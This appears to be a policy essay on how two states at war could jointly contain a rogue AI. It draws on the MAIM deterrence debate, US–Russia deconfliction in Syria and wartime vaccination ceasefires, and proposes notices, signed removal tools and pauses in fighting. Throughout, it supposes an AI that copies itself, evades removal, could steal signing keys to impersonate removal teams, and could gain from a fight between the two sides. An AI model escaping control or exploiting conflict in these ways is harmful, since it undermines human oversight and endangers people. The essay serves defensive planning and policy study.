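Attackers can take a whole site offline by damaging its cooling equipment, without destroying the computers. But that would leave the disks intact, possibly with stored copies of the AI. The engineers who could have searched the disks might be dead or in a shelter, and their government would be less willing to share anything they did find.

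The best-known argument for using such threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with physical attacks on data centers. If every state expected this sabotage, none would try to gain sole control.

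MAIM is meant to stop dangerous projects in peacetime, but a belligerent could apply the same logic to a rogue AI that is already loose by threatening to switch off the enemy's data centers if the enemy doesn't. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the game, a state that kept its computers running while the enemy's were off gained only 5 more than it would have by joining the shutdown. A threat that lowered the expected payoff of running by more than 5 would therefore make joining the better choice. In the original version, joining is already worthwhile and the problem is trust, which a threat could easily make worse.

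Carrying out the threat is much less attractive. Suppose a state shuts down alone, attacks the enemy's data centers, and suffers losses of 20 from retaliation. The attack would have to raise the chance of containment above 70% for the state to lose less than if both sides kept running. That is almost as high as the 80% chance the example assigns to a voluntary shutdown.

Critics doubt that states could know when to strike. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that counting chips and data centers reveals too little about a rival's progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when China's DeepSeek released a strong model that needed far less computing power than its American rivals. A state might therefore miss a real danger, or bomb a harmless cloud service and start a war.

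Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a missile launch, while AI advances in small steps. They also doubt that threats of sabotage are credible, because the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer to tolerate American AI. Even a successful attack might only delay a project, because its owners could rebuild or move elsewhere.

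Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missile threats would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

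Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM. They make several more specific points:

- Deterrence can work without an exact trigger. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said precisely what would provoke retaliation.
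- There is one fairly clear trigger, a large fleet of AIs that design their own successors without human help. Most projections give this process months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act.
- The largest data centers are too big and hot to hide easily underground, and security at most AI companies is poor, so sabotage is feasible.
- Attackers don't need to be identifiable, because a project's owners will fear sabotage whoever carries it out.
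- States rarely accept inspections without a strong reason, and the threat of sabotage could give them one.

The first reply is persuasive within its scope, but a rogue AI weakens some of the others. An AI that copies itself in under an hour leaves no time for the warnings and talks that are possible during a months-long project. Anonymous sabotage would be especially harmful during a joint containment, because each side might blame the other for damage the AI had done. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that such schemes depend on attackers being able to detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. Once copies have spread to small machines or neutral countries, destroying the largest data centers may no longer be enough.

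A threat to bomb a data center is easier to believe from a government that is already bombing other targets. But it is also less persuasive, because the enemy may expect to lose the data center whether or not it cooperates. To encourage a shutdown, the government making the threat therefore has to promise to spare data centers that are shut down. Between nuclear powers, even a limited strike could lead to a much larger war.

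The two sides may also be very unequal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that mutual threats of sabotage are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's AI work and can disrupt it. Iran could reach data centers in the Gulf but not those on the American mainland, while American aircraft could strike almost anywhere in Iran.

Mazarr's alternative is for the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to protect their societies against AI accidents and misuse. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise calls for AI infrastructure that can survive a crisis. A government that felt secure would have less reason to strike first, and resilient services would make a shutdown less damaging. But Mazarr would also hide, disperse and harden parts of the AI infrastructure,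 which would make it harder to find every copy of a rogue AI and to check that the enemy had switched off its computers. States could partly avoid this problem by building protected sites with manual switches and keeping a complete list of them for their own emergency teams.

Governments have not worked out when they would use force. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to explore when and how they would try to stop China from building human-level AI. A second scenario could start with a rogue AI already running in both countries and let the players representing China offer a joint shutdown. A belligerent that decides to disable a data center should first name the site, share evidence that the AI is there, and give the owner a short deadline to switch it off.

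## Keeping enemy forces from clashing while both act against a third party

Even if two governments agree to remove a rogue AI, their forces will still be at war, and their engineers may end up working on the same machines. Each side could then mistake the other's clean-up for an attack. Armies that fight a common enemy in the same airspace face a similar problem and usually handle it by deconfliction, which means exchanging enough information to avoid hitting each other by accident, without joint command or shared aims.

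Without such contact, even allies can shoot at each other. The Moscow Times' *The US and Russian Militaries Are Talking Again* (2026) describes how Soviet troops fired across the Elbe in 1945 at Americans they took for Germans. An American lieutenant, William Robertson, had to find a German prisoner who spoke Russian to tell the Soviet troops that they were facing Americans.

### What deconfliction leaves out

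In deconfliction, each side tells the other where and when it will operate and roughly what it will be doing. It keeps its intelligence, its methods, and often its exact targets secret. Cooperation goes further and can include dividing up targets or planning attacks together. A government that considers its enemy's war a crime can refuse to cooperate and still want deconfliction, because a collision could kill its own pilots.

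American law has allowed for this distinction. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding bilateral military cooperation with Russia. Lamborn's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 114-14*, a version proposed for fiscal 2016, would have kept the ban until the defense secretary certified that Russia had stopped occupying Ukrainian territory and ended its aggressive activities. The law for fiscal 2017 contained a similar ban. CNN's *Defense bill offers harsh words for Russia and China* (2018) reports that Congress kept it for 2019, although Moscow was proposing closer cooperation at the time.

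Deconfliction continued under the ban. In February 2017, the top American officer, General Joseph Dunford, met his Russian counterpart, Valery Gerasimov, in Azerbaijan. Dunford said afterwards that the law allowed only the minimum needed to avoid clashes over Syria and to set up a crisis line, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Congress later specified that the ban does not limit talks meant to reduce the risk of conflict.

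The same reading of the law would probably let American and Russian teams tell each other which machines they were cleaning. Lending the Russians a removal tool would look much more like cooperation, so officials would want an exemption first. A separate law has restricted what the US military may show the Chinese military since 1999, and could cause similar hesitation.

### The arrangement in Syria

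Russia began bombing in Syria on September 30, 2015. An American-led coalition had already been attacking Islamic State there for a year, and Russia and the United States supported opposite sides in the civil war. Three weeks later the two countries signed a memorandum on air safety. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., Russia Sign Memorandum on Air Safety in Syria* lists as its main parts rules of conduct for aircrews, agreed radio frequencies, a communication line on the ground, and a working group for problems. The memorandum created no zones of cooperation and did not require either side to share intelligence or targets.

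Inside Defense's *US, Russia sign Syrian airspace agreement* adds that the rules covered drones and told aircraft to keep a "safe distance". When reporters asked what distance was safe, the Pentagon's spokesman said anything that seemed threatening or hostile could be a violation. Russia had asked the Americans not to publish the terms, so outsiders could not judge who had broken them. In May 2016 the two sides promised to follow the memorandum as long as both operated in Syria, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on US-Russia Video Conference* (2016).

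The line failed badly on September 17, 2016. Coalition aircraft bombed what their analysts believed was an Islamic State position near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria. The men there were probably Syrian government troops or their allies, but they had no flags or recognizable uniforms. KRCU's *Pentagon Finds Human Errors Led To Strikes On Syrian Government-Aligned Troops* (2016) gives the sequence from the American investigation:

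| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Before the strikes | The coalition uses the line for the first time to announce an imminent strike, but gives the wrong coordinates |
| 13:55 | The strikes begin |
| 14:25 | A Russian officer calls, finds that his usual American contact is not available, and decides to wait |
| 14:52 | The Russians say that the strikes are hitting Syrian forces |
| 14:56 | The strikes end |

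The coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes during the 27 minutes that the Russian officer waited. *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation* (Pellerin) reports that investigators could confirm only 15 deaths, while the Syrian government counted 62 and the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights 84. Within two days, Syria declared a fragile ceasefire over. The coalition then asked the Russians to pass on critical information immediately, CNN (2016) reports, and changed how it used the line itself.

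According to CENTCOM's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016), investigators also blamed the analysts for labeling the men as Islamic State early and then interpreting later evidence to fit that label. A team hunting a rogue AI could make the same mistake. It might find an unknown program that hides and deletes files, label it a copy of the AI, and attack it, when the program is really the enemy's tool for removing the AI.

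On April 7, 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in response to a chemical attack. It used the line to warn Russia roughly an hour ahead, so that Russian personnel at the base could take cover. Russia then announced that it was suspending the memorandum. In early May, Dunford and Gerasimov agreed to return to it fully. Russia announced another suspension in June after an American pilot shot down a Syrian jet, but Dunford said the next day that the two sides were still talking on the line. Both governments evidently found it useful to protest politically without ending the calls.

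By then the ground forces were also converging. In 2017, American and Russian officers settled on the Euphrates as a rough boundary. Syrian government forces and their Russian allies would mostly stay to the west, while the Americans and the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led militia, stayed to the east. A river is easy to recognize from the air and on the ground, but each side still kept some positions on the other's bank.

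### Fighting with the line open at Khasham

On the night of February 7, 2018, several hundred fighters attacked a Syrian Democratic Forces headquarters near Khasham, about eight kilometers east of the agreed line. American advisers were inside. In CENTCOM's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018), the commander of the coalition's air forces explains how the line worked that week:

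1. The coalition watched fighters and equipment gather for about a week, and reminded the Russians that its people were at the headquarters.
2. When the attackers opened fire with tanks and artillery, the coalition immediately called the Russians.
3. After the calls, it approved strikes. Aircraft and artillery hit the attackers for more than three hours.
4. The coalition ceased fire when the attackers retreated.

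American officials estimated that about 100 of the 300 to 500 attackers died. PONARS Eurasia puts the deaths at 200 to 300 and reports that most of the attackers spoke Russian. Many worked for a Russian private military company. Russia's foreign ministry admitted only that perhaps five people, "presumably Russian citizens", had died, according to The War Zone's *Russian Mercenaries Take The Lead In Attacks On US And Allied Forces*. US Defense Secretary James Mattis later told senators that the Russian command had said the attackers were not its people.

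The line could not prevent the battle because the officers answering it either did not control the attackers or would not admit that they did. But their denial let the Americans bomb the attackers without openly fighting Russia, and it meant Moscow did not have to avenge them. Lake (2018), in *Don't Be Fooled*, complained that Mattis had given Putin "plausible deniability" for an attack on American troops. The complaint is fair as far as blame goes, but accusing Moscow that night would have made a wider fight more likely.

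It is hard to say how often the arrangement failed. In November 2018, the American envoy for Syria said that US and Russian forces had clashed several times without publicity, but the Pentagon denied it (The Washington Times, 2018). Neither country is known to have shot down the other's aircraft in Syria, although in 2023 Russian jets flew dangerously close to American drones and damaged one with flares.

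### The loss of a Russian Il-20

Israel had its own hotline to the Russian forces in Syria, where Israeli aircraft were attacking Iranian and Hezbollah weapons. On September 17, 2018, four Israeli F-16s bombed a warehouse in Latakia, about 25 kilometers from Russia's main air base. About 20 minutes later a Syrian missile hit a Russian Il-20 intelligence plane that was coming in to land, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian Ties With Israel Under Strain*. All 15 people on board died.

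Russia said that Israel had called less than a minute before the strike. Linn, Shoval and Kahana (2018) report in *Russia blames Israel 'entirely' for plane shot down over Syria* that Russia also said the caller had announced targets in northern Syria, so the Russian command ordered the plane back to base and into the line of fire. Russia blamed an Israeli officer for confusing the Russian words for north and west. It also accused the Israeli pilots of using the plane as cover. An Israeli officer quoted by TASS said that the notice had been "much more than one minute" and that the Israeli jets had already left when the missile hit.

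Russia also claimed to have used the line 310 times and said Israel had used it 25 times. Nielsen (2018), in *Israel has reckless attitude to safety, says Russia after Il-20 crash*, finds the numbers credible because Israel could easily have refuted false ones. But late notice was probably only part of the problem. The Syrian crew that fired wasn't on the line, and Russia had some 20 minutes after the strike to tell Syrian gunners where its plane was. Eurasia Daily Monitor also faults Russia for poor air traffic control at its base and for failing to restrain its ally.

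Russia responded by promising Syria better air defense missiles and jamming navigation signals off the coast, but it did not close the line. Four days after the crash, the Israeli officer said the two sides had last used it an hour earlier.

### Coordination without any agreement

Some enemies have avoided clashing without a memorandum or a line between them. In Iraq, American aircraft and militias backed by Iran both fought Islamic State from 2014, while the American and Iranian governments each denied working with the other. The Iraqi government acted as an intermediary. In March 2015 a militia offensive against Tikrit stalled, and Iraq asked for American air strikes. The Americans agreed on condition that the militias pull back from the front. Some militias withdrew in protest, the strikes went ahead, and government forces announced the city's capture within a week.

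The United States and the Taliban were both fighting the local branch of Islamic State in eastern Afghanistan. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that an American special operations team listened to Taliban communications to learn where the Taliban were about to attack the group, then bombed the group's positions there. The team never had to speak to the Taliban, but it needed excellent intelligence about them and could not warn them if a plan changed.

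The understanding in Iraq didn't last long after the common enemy lost its territory. By 2019 the militias were firing rockets at bases that housed Americans, and the American strike on Qassem Soleimani in January 2020 also killed one of their leaders.

Tacit coordination could work against a rogue AI if each side cleaned only its own machines and left the other's engineers alone. It would be unreliable on shared machines, because an engineer can't see who an unknown program belongs to the way a pilot can see where another army's front line runs.

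### Rules for two teams removing the same AI

The national border can mostly keep the two sides apart, as the Euphrates did in Syria. Each government removes the AI from computers on its own territory and stays out of the other's. But the border doesn't settle who should act in a neutral data center where both sides rent machines, or in one in occupied territory that both claim. Each army's hackers probably also have secret access to some of the other's networks. If they find the AI there, they should send the owner a warning with the AI's file fingerprints and let the owner remove it, because deleting it themselves would look like sabotage.

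The working parts of the Syrian arrangement could be adapted like this:

| Part | In Syria | On networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A defined area** | Opposite banks of the Euphrates | Each side's own territory, plus an agreed division of the machines in each neutral data center |
| **A defined common enemy** | Islamic State, though Russia also bombed other rebels and called them terrorists | Files and running programs that match a shared list. Everything else on the machine is out of bounds |
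| **Advance notice** | Calls before some strikes | The general area a day ahead, and the particular machines about 15 minutes ahead |
| **A duty officer** | A familiar contact, which cost 27 minutes when he was away | A named engineer on each shift, but whoever answers must take the message |
| **A rule for disputes** | A working group and video conferences | A pause on the affected machines, then a comparison of records within an hour |

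The fifteen-minute warning is a compromise. The Il-20 shootdown showed that a last-minute call is of little use, but an AI that can copy itself in half an hour might use a longer warning to escape. The day-ahead notice can be vague enough to reveal little.

A notice for particular machines might read:

> From 14:20 to 15:20 UTC, our team will remove copies of the AI from 212 machines in hall B of the neutral site. The team will work from the two addresses below. Its tool saves each machine's memory, stops the AI and deletes the files named in shared list C. The tool will copy nothing else and leave nothing installed. We have attached its fingerprint. Call the duty engineer if you see anything different.

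The notice leaves out how the team found the AI and which security holes it used, so the enemy learns much less than it would from shared intelligence.

Each tool would also need a mark that identifies it to the other side. The coalition could see no markings on the troops near Deir ez-Zor, and an unmarked removal tool could be attacked as they were. Each team could sign its tool with a secret digital key so that the other side can check who made it, since the AI could easily copy a simple label in the program's name. The keys should stay on machines with no network connection, because an AI that stole one could pass itself off as a removal team.

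Some systems should be off limits to the other side's teams even if the AI is on them:

- nuclear command and early-warning systems
- air defense networks
- the controls of power grids, dams and water supplies
- hospitals
- the equipment that carries messages between the two governments

The agreement should specify by category which systems are off limits to the other side, because a list of addresses would help anyone planning an attack. The owner removes the AI from these systems and reports only whether it is still there. A team that finds it has entered one by mistake should stop, disconnect and call the duty engineer at once.

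The United States and Russia already have a channel for part of this work. According to MilitarySpot, they agreed in 2013 to use the links between their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, set up in 1987 and staffed around the clock, for formal inquiries about serious cyber incidents. This lets one government ask whether the other was responsible after an intrusion. To avoid clashes, the two governments would also have to notify each other before their teams begin, perhaps hundreds of times a day, so the engineers would need a separate line.

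### Noticing a breach

Notices make real attacks easier to spot. Suppose one side sees 200 removals a day by the enemy's teams and 5 real attacks that look similar. Without notices, all 205 intrusions are unexplained and only about 2% are attacks, so tired analysts may start to ignore them all. If the enemy announces 95% of its removals, only 10 removals and the 5 attacks remain unexplained. A third of the unexplained intrusions are then attacks, which is enough to justify investigating each one.

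An attacker would therefore try to use an announced removal as cover, as Russia accused Israel of using the Il-20. The other side should check each removal against its notice and be suspicious if the tool's fingerprint is different, the team reads files that aren't on the shared list, or somebody still has access after the announced time. Defenders can also leave decoy documents on the machines that a removal team has no reason to open, such as a file called "missile inventory", and set an alarm for whenever a program opens one.

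Teams could also keep sealed records. Each tool logs every command, and once an hour the team sends only the log's cryptographic fingerprint to a neutral country. In a dispute, the team shows the log to the neutral country's engineers, who use the fingerprint to check whether anyone has changed the log. A dishonest team could leave commands out from the start, so the engineers should also compare the log with the data center's own records.

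Proxies would be harder to control than the governments' own teams. Volunteer hackers, criminal groups and private security companies may all join the hunt for the AI, or use it as an excuse to break into computers. Each government should send its notices to the groups it works with and accept responsibility for what they do. If it denies that a group is acting for it, the other side should be free to block that group and remove its tools, as the Americans were free to fire at Khasham. The response should be limited to the affected machines, because the attackers might be part of the rogue AI, which would gain a great deal from a fight between the two teams.

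A single late notice may be an honest mistake, so the pattern over several days is more informative. The arrangement is failing if one side gives nearly all the notices, if notices keep arriving after the work has begun, or if the duty engineer can never say who is responsible. It would be worse if one side's removals repeatedly came just before its air strikes in the same area.

The injured side could then stop sharing a particular data center or demand longer notice. But it should keep the line open, as Russia did in 2017 and again in 2018, because the next unexplained intrusion might come from the AI. Engineers who have to drive through a battlefield to reach a damaged data center would need a pause in the fighting, because none of these rules would protect them.

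## Pausing fighting for joint work: vaccination and disease control in war

Enemies have often stopped fighting for a few hours or days to let other people work, usually to vaccinate children. *Pragmatically Approaching a Vaccination Ceasefire for Polio in Gaza* (Wise, Badanjak and Russell, 2024) counts 74 ceasefires for vaccination or similar health work between 1985 and 2018, most of them in Afghanistan, El Salvador and Sri Lanka. It found little evidence that these ceasefires helped to end wars, but engineers who have to reach a damaged data center only need enough safe hours to do the job.

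### El Salvador's "days of tranquility"

By 1984, El Salvador's government had been fighting the FMLN rebels for four years, and preventable diseases were killing many children in the war zones. That July, James Grant, the head of UNICEF, suggested to President José Napoleón Duarte that a campaign for children's health might win enough support to interrupt even a civil war.

In *Facilitating safe access to immunizations for children in El Salvador*, Aust and Goens collect accounts of how the two sides agreed. At first, each side suspected that a truce would help the other. Over several months, health officials briefed rebel representatives, who passed the information to their field commanders so that the commanders could decide for themselves. The Catholic archbishop then assured Duarte that the rebels would hold their fire, and Duarte ordered the army to do the same. The Los Angeles Times'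 *The World* (1985) calls the result an "undeclared truce".

The fighting stopped on three Sundays in 1985. Health workers, volunteers and some of the rebels vaccinated 217,000 children under five on February 3, 265,000 on March 3 and 241,000 on April 21. Some accounts add these figures together and report 720,000 children, but the campaign's target group was about 400,000, so many children must have come more than once.

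The war continued between the Sunday truces. On April 8, government paratroopers landed at the town of Arcatao and rounded up its residents, according to Unfinished Sentences' *“El Desembarco” in Arcatao*, but the truce 13 days later still held. The two sides repeated the truces every year until 1991, and the share of children vaccinated rose from 3% to about 80%, according to The Communication Initiative's *Breathing Space*, which summarizes a University of Edinburgh report.

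UNICEF arranged a truce for vaccination in Lebanon in 1987 without any formal agreement. About six months ahead, its staff told the government their plans, then told the militias and foreign forces. They reported each meeting to the press, so any group that broke the truce would have done so in public.

### Sudan's guinea worm ceasefire

In 1994, Sudan reported a third of the world's cases of guinea worm, a parasite that people swallow in unclean water. No vaccine or drug works against it, but a cloth filter keeps it out of drinking water. Many of the infected villages lay in the south, where a civil war had been going on for 12 years. Former US president Jimmy Carter negotiated a two-month ceasefire, which the government announced on March 27, 1995.

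The health workers weren't ready, and the faster work began only in late April, halfway through the two-month cease-fire, according to *Implementation of Health Initiatives During a Cease-Fire* (1995) by the CDC, the US public health agency. On April 27, health leaders from both sides met in Juba and exchanged maps of infected villages. By June 13, teams had visited 2,028 villages and handed out 87,703 filters. They also vaccinated more than 30,000 children against polio.

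Nobody had previously recorded the disease in at least 651 of those villages, nearly a third of them. Two enemies comparing lists of infected machines would probably also find both lists much too short, so they should plan for more work than they first expect.

Both sides agreed to extend the ceasefire. The Carter Center's *Historic Cease-fire Gave Guinea Worm Program the Break It Needed* gives its length as about six months and the total number of filters as 200,000. After the fighting resumed, the Carter Center helped coordinate reports from both sides through offices in Khartoum, the government's capital, and Nairobi, where many aid groups working in rebel areas had their headquarters. Officials met every three months, alternating between the two cities.

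### The polio campaign in Gaza

Laboratories confirmed poliovirus in Gaza's sewage on July 16, 2024. On August 16, the health ministry reported that polio had paralyzed a 10-month-old child, and WHO and UNICEF asked all parties for seven days of pauses in the fighting. Israel was refusing a general ceasefire until Hamas released its hostages, so the request did not cover the hostages.

The negotiators never published a record of their talks, but Sabahelzain, Agha and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the outline in *Polio vaccination campaigns in conflicts*. WHO's local office negotiated with the Israeli defense ministry unit that handles civilian affairs in Gaza, while UN officials and other go-betweens talked to Hamas. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken reportedly pressed Israel directly, which Sabahelzain and colleagues consider a likely deciding factor. WHO announced a preliminary agreement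 on August 29, and vaccination began three days later.

The figures for the three rounds come from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Around 560 000 children vaccinated in first round of polio campaign* (2024), UNICEF and WHO's *Second round of polio campaign in Gaza completed amid ongoing conflict* (2024), and WHO and UNICEF's *Humanitarian access improves quality of polio vaccination campaign in the Gaza Strip* (2025).

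| Round | Hours and zones | Children under 10 vaccinated | Interruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 1–12, 2024 | Nine hours a day, in central, then southern, then northern Gaza | 558,963 | Damaged roads, insecurity and fuel shortages, but all three phases went ahead |
| October–November 2024 | The same order, but only Gaza City in the north | 556,774 | Bombardment postponed the northern phase from October 23 to November 2 |
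| February 22–26, 2025 | All of Gaza at once, during a general ceasefire | Nearly 603,000 | None known |

The second round missed an estimated 7,000 to 10,000 children in the far north. On the day the northern phase resumed, a strike hit a clinic in Gaza City where parents were bringing children for vaccination, injuring six people by WHO's count. The Israeli military denied attacking the area at that time. The campaign continued, but in a smaller area than both sides had accepted in September.

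Vaccinators marked each child's little finger with purple dye, and the organizers sent 65 independent monitors to look for the marks. This showed how many children had been vaccinated, but not whether the virus had gone. WHO and UNICEF's *Mass polio vaccination campaign to continue in the Gaza Strip* (2025) reports that sewage samples still contained the virus, which led to the third round. In that round, the teams had access to every zone at once and reached about 40,000 more children than before, including some whom fighting had driven from one zone to another during the earlier rounds.

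### Disease reports across front lines

A pause is useful only if somebody knows where to work. Before the Second World War, the health organization of the League of Nations, the UN's forerunner, collected weekly counts of dangerous diseases and broadcast them by radio. It sent only the numbers and let each port decide how to respond. The numbers always came in the same order, with plague first. In 1936, an operator sent one wrong letter that changed smallpox in Calcutta to plague, but anyone listening could tell there was a mistake because plague was out of order.

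The reports continued after the war began. Tworek (2019), in *Communicable Disease*, found that in late 1939 every participating country and port except the Soviet Union was still contributing. Even Japan still sent figures, although it had left the League in 1933 and was at war with China. Then the belligerents began to see the figures as a weapon. American officials stopped sending them after September 1940, India's colonial government in November 1940, and Britain in September 1941. British officials feared that the figures would help the enemy plan its campaigns, and they couldn't control who listened to the radio broadcasts. In February 1942 the Japanese invasion forced the staff of the League's Singapore office to flee. Yves Biraud, who ran the reporting in Geneva, kept the weekly record going with almost no staff.

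League officials found the British attitude baffling, but Biraud's own work suggests it was reasonable. In *The Present Menace of Typhus Fever in Europe* (Biraud, 1943), he counted 6 civilian cases of typhus in Germany in 1940, 395 in 1941 and 1,732 in the first half of 1942. Germany did not publish figures for its soldiers or prisoners of war. Biraud concluded from how fast and how widely the civilian cases had spread that typhus must be active among these soldiers or prisoners, or in the occupied east. An enemy could likewise infer from counts of infected civilian computers that a nearby military network was infected. National totals would reveal less than regional ones, but they would also be less useful for finding copies of the AI.

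Syria's civil war produced two separate early warning systems for disease. The health ministry and WHO set one up in 2012 for government territory. The Assistance Coordination Unit, an opposition aid body based in Turkey, started the other in 2013 for areas outside government control. *The early warning and response systems in Syria* (Alhaffar, Abbara and colleagues, 2025) found that the two communicated little and used different methods. The opposition's system reported about nine times as many cases a year, although fewer people lived in its area. That could reflect more disease, double counting, or missed cases on the government side.

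In October 2013, health workers detected polio in eastern Syria, but accounts differ on which disease surveillance system found it. *COVID-19 response in northwest Syria* credits the opposition's system, which had recently started. *Response to a Large Polio Outbreak in a Setting of Conflict* names a system with the same name but attributes it to WHO, while *Measles in conflict-affected northern Syria* says the opposition's system was created because of the outbreak. The outbreak was in an area where the government's reporting was weak. By the end of 2014, the opposition's system covered about 10 million people and had raised 3,502 alerts, according to *The role of public health information in assistance to populations*.

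Two states looking for a rogue AI could likewise each search their own territory and send the results to a neutral office. They would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a copy, or they could spend days arguing over whose figures were wrong. Finding copies also doesn't guarantee access to them. In Syria's Deir ez-Zor province, two vaccination campaigns in 2016 reported reaching only 7% and 23% of children, according to *Strategic Response to an Outbreak of Circulating Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Type 2*, which also mentions intermittent bans on campaigns. Polio returned to the country the next year and paralyzed 74 children.

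### Spies, bans and rearmament

In 2011 the CIA used a fake hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Pakistan to search for Osama bin Laden. A Pakistani doctor sent vaccinators to the town where the CIA suspected bin Laden was living, apparently to collect DNA from his family. There is no public evidence that they got any. American commandos killed bin Laden that May, and the press exposed the scheme in July.

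Other vaccinators suffered as a result. In 2012, Taliban commanders banned vaccination in areas they controlled, and that December gunmen killed at least eight polio workers within three days. Later teams traveled with armed guards, which made some communities even more suspicious, according to The Communication Initiative. The guards became targets too. PRIO's *What Happens to Childhood Vaccine Rates in Conflict Zones?* mentions a police officer whom the Pakistani Taliban killed while he was protecting a polio team. Pakistan's polio cases rose from 58 in 2012 to 306 in 2014. In 2014, the White House promised that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programs in its operations.

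The scheme was not the only cause, since false rumors can do similar harm. In 2003, leaders in northern Nigeria halted a polio campaign because they believed it was a Western plan to sterilize Muslims. But in Pakistan the suspicion of spying was correct, which made it much harder to answer.

The Afghan Taliban had often let vaccinators work, but in May 2018 they banned house-to-house vaccination in areas they controlled because they suspected the visitors of gathering information for air strikes. In April 2019 they barred WHO and the Red Cross for several months, then allowed vaccination only in health centers. Afghanistan recorded 21 cases of wild polio in 2018 and 56 in 2020, though the COVID-19 pandemic also interrupted the campaigns that year. A similar compromise could help states contain a rogue AI. If a government won't let foreign technicians into its data centers, its own staff could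 bring suspect disks to a neutral site.

Armies can also use a pause to recover. A few months before the Sudan ceasefire, Carter had arranged a four-month general ceasefire across Bosnia, starting on January 1, 1995. Both sides used it to rest, rearm and train, and the Bosnian government's army attacked in March, before it expired. A nine-hour pause in one part of Gaza gave commanders much less time to do this, and they knew exactly when the fighting could resume.

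### How a rogue AI compares

Sabahelzain and colleagues explain the success of polio campaigns mainly by strong international backing, short pauses, results that are easy to measure, and a focus on children, whom nobody sees as fighters. Together with the other cases, this suggests five conditions for a technical truce:

| Condition | Polio vaccination | Rogue AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides benefit | The virus can cross the front line | Met if the AI is on both sides' networks, though one may suffer more |
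| Little military value | Small children don't fight | Not met: the same computers may choose targets and hold secrets |
| A trusted third party | WHO, UNICEF or a church | Not yet met: no organization has a comparable record |
| Short duration | Hours or days, on known dates | Met for most repairs, but not always for a full clean-up |
| Results each side can count | Marked fingers | Partly met: engineers can count clean machines, but not the copies they missed |

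The second condition is the most serious problem, as water supplies show. Clean water protects both sides from disease, just as vaccination does, but Sabahelzain and colleagues found that warring parties rarely pause fighting for work on water and sewage. Fighters also need the water, and whoever controls the pipes can use them to apply pressure. Israel supplied much of Gaza's drinking water through three main pipes and threatened in March 2025 to reduce it unless Hamas released the remaining hostages. Data centers are more useful to an army than water pipes, so a belligerent would have even more reason to refuse a pause.

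Fear of a shared disaster can lead states at war to pause fighting. In September 2025, the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant lost its last outside power line and had to cool its reactors with diesel generators. The IAEA arranged local ceasefires with Russia and Ukraine so that crews could repair the lines, and the plant regained outside power after a month. Electricity has obvious military value, but neither side wanted a reactor accident. Two governments at war would probably have to fear a rogue AI about as much as a reactor accident before they allowed similar work on a data center.

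Protecting the host's secrets is harder. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a surprise inspection may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. That would defeat the purpose if the AI is on those computers. So the host's own staff should do the work inside the machines, while neutral technicians check only that the outside cables are disconnected, the power meters read close to zero, and the door seals are intact. The technicians would learn the size of the building but not its contents. They also couldn't confirm that the host had removed every copy, so the neutral office would need trap computers outside to catch any that reappeared, as the sewage tests did for polio.

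Technicians from neutral countries could serve as the third party. The two governments could approve a list of them before a crisis, and each side could strike off names it distrusts. Both should promise never to recruit these technicians as spies, because if one were exposed, technicians might never be let in again. The temptation would be strong, since a visit to an enemy data center is worth far more to an intelligence agency than a visit to a clinic.

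Pausing the fighting one zone at a time, as in Gaza, would suit some of the work, but not all of it. Crews can repair power lines area by area, but infected data centers must all be off at the same time, because a cleaned machine, unlike a vaccinated child, can be reinfected from the next zone.

Even the quickest of these arrangements took too long to negotiate for use against a rogue AI. El Salvador's first truce came about seven months after Grant's suggestion, and Gaza's first pause came 16 days after the formal appeal. The governments should agree on the terms in peacetime, so that in a crisis they only have to fill in the places and times.

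### What a pause could cover

A pause could protect three kinds of work:

- **Power and cable repair.** Hospitals and manual controls need electricity while the data centers are off, and the two governments need a working line between them. The agreement should name the damaged equipment, the crews and their roads.
- **Access for neutral technicians.** They need a safe route, fixed hours and permission to leave at any time. They should carry no phones or storage devices into a data center.
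- **No strikes on data centers during a shutdown.** The protection should extend to the staff, cooling equipment and generators. Under the laws of war, a data center that serves an army can be a lawful target, so the promise has to come from the agreement itself. It would end, after a warning, if the owner switched the military computers back on.

A notice might read:

> From 06:00 to 15:00 on June 3, 4 and 5, neither side will attack the northern substation, data center 7 or the road that joins them. Neither side will move troops, weapons or ammunition along this road during these hours. Twelve neutral technicians will travel in three white vehicles. Data center 7 will stay off for all three days. If the pause breaks down, the technicians will have one hour to leave.

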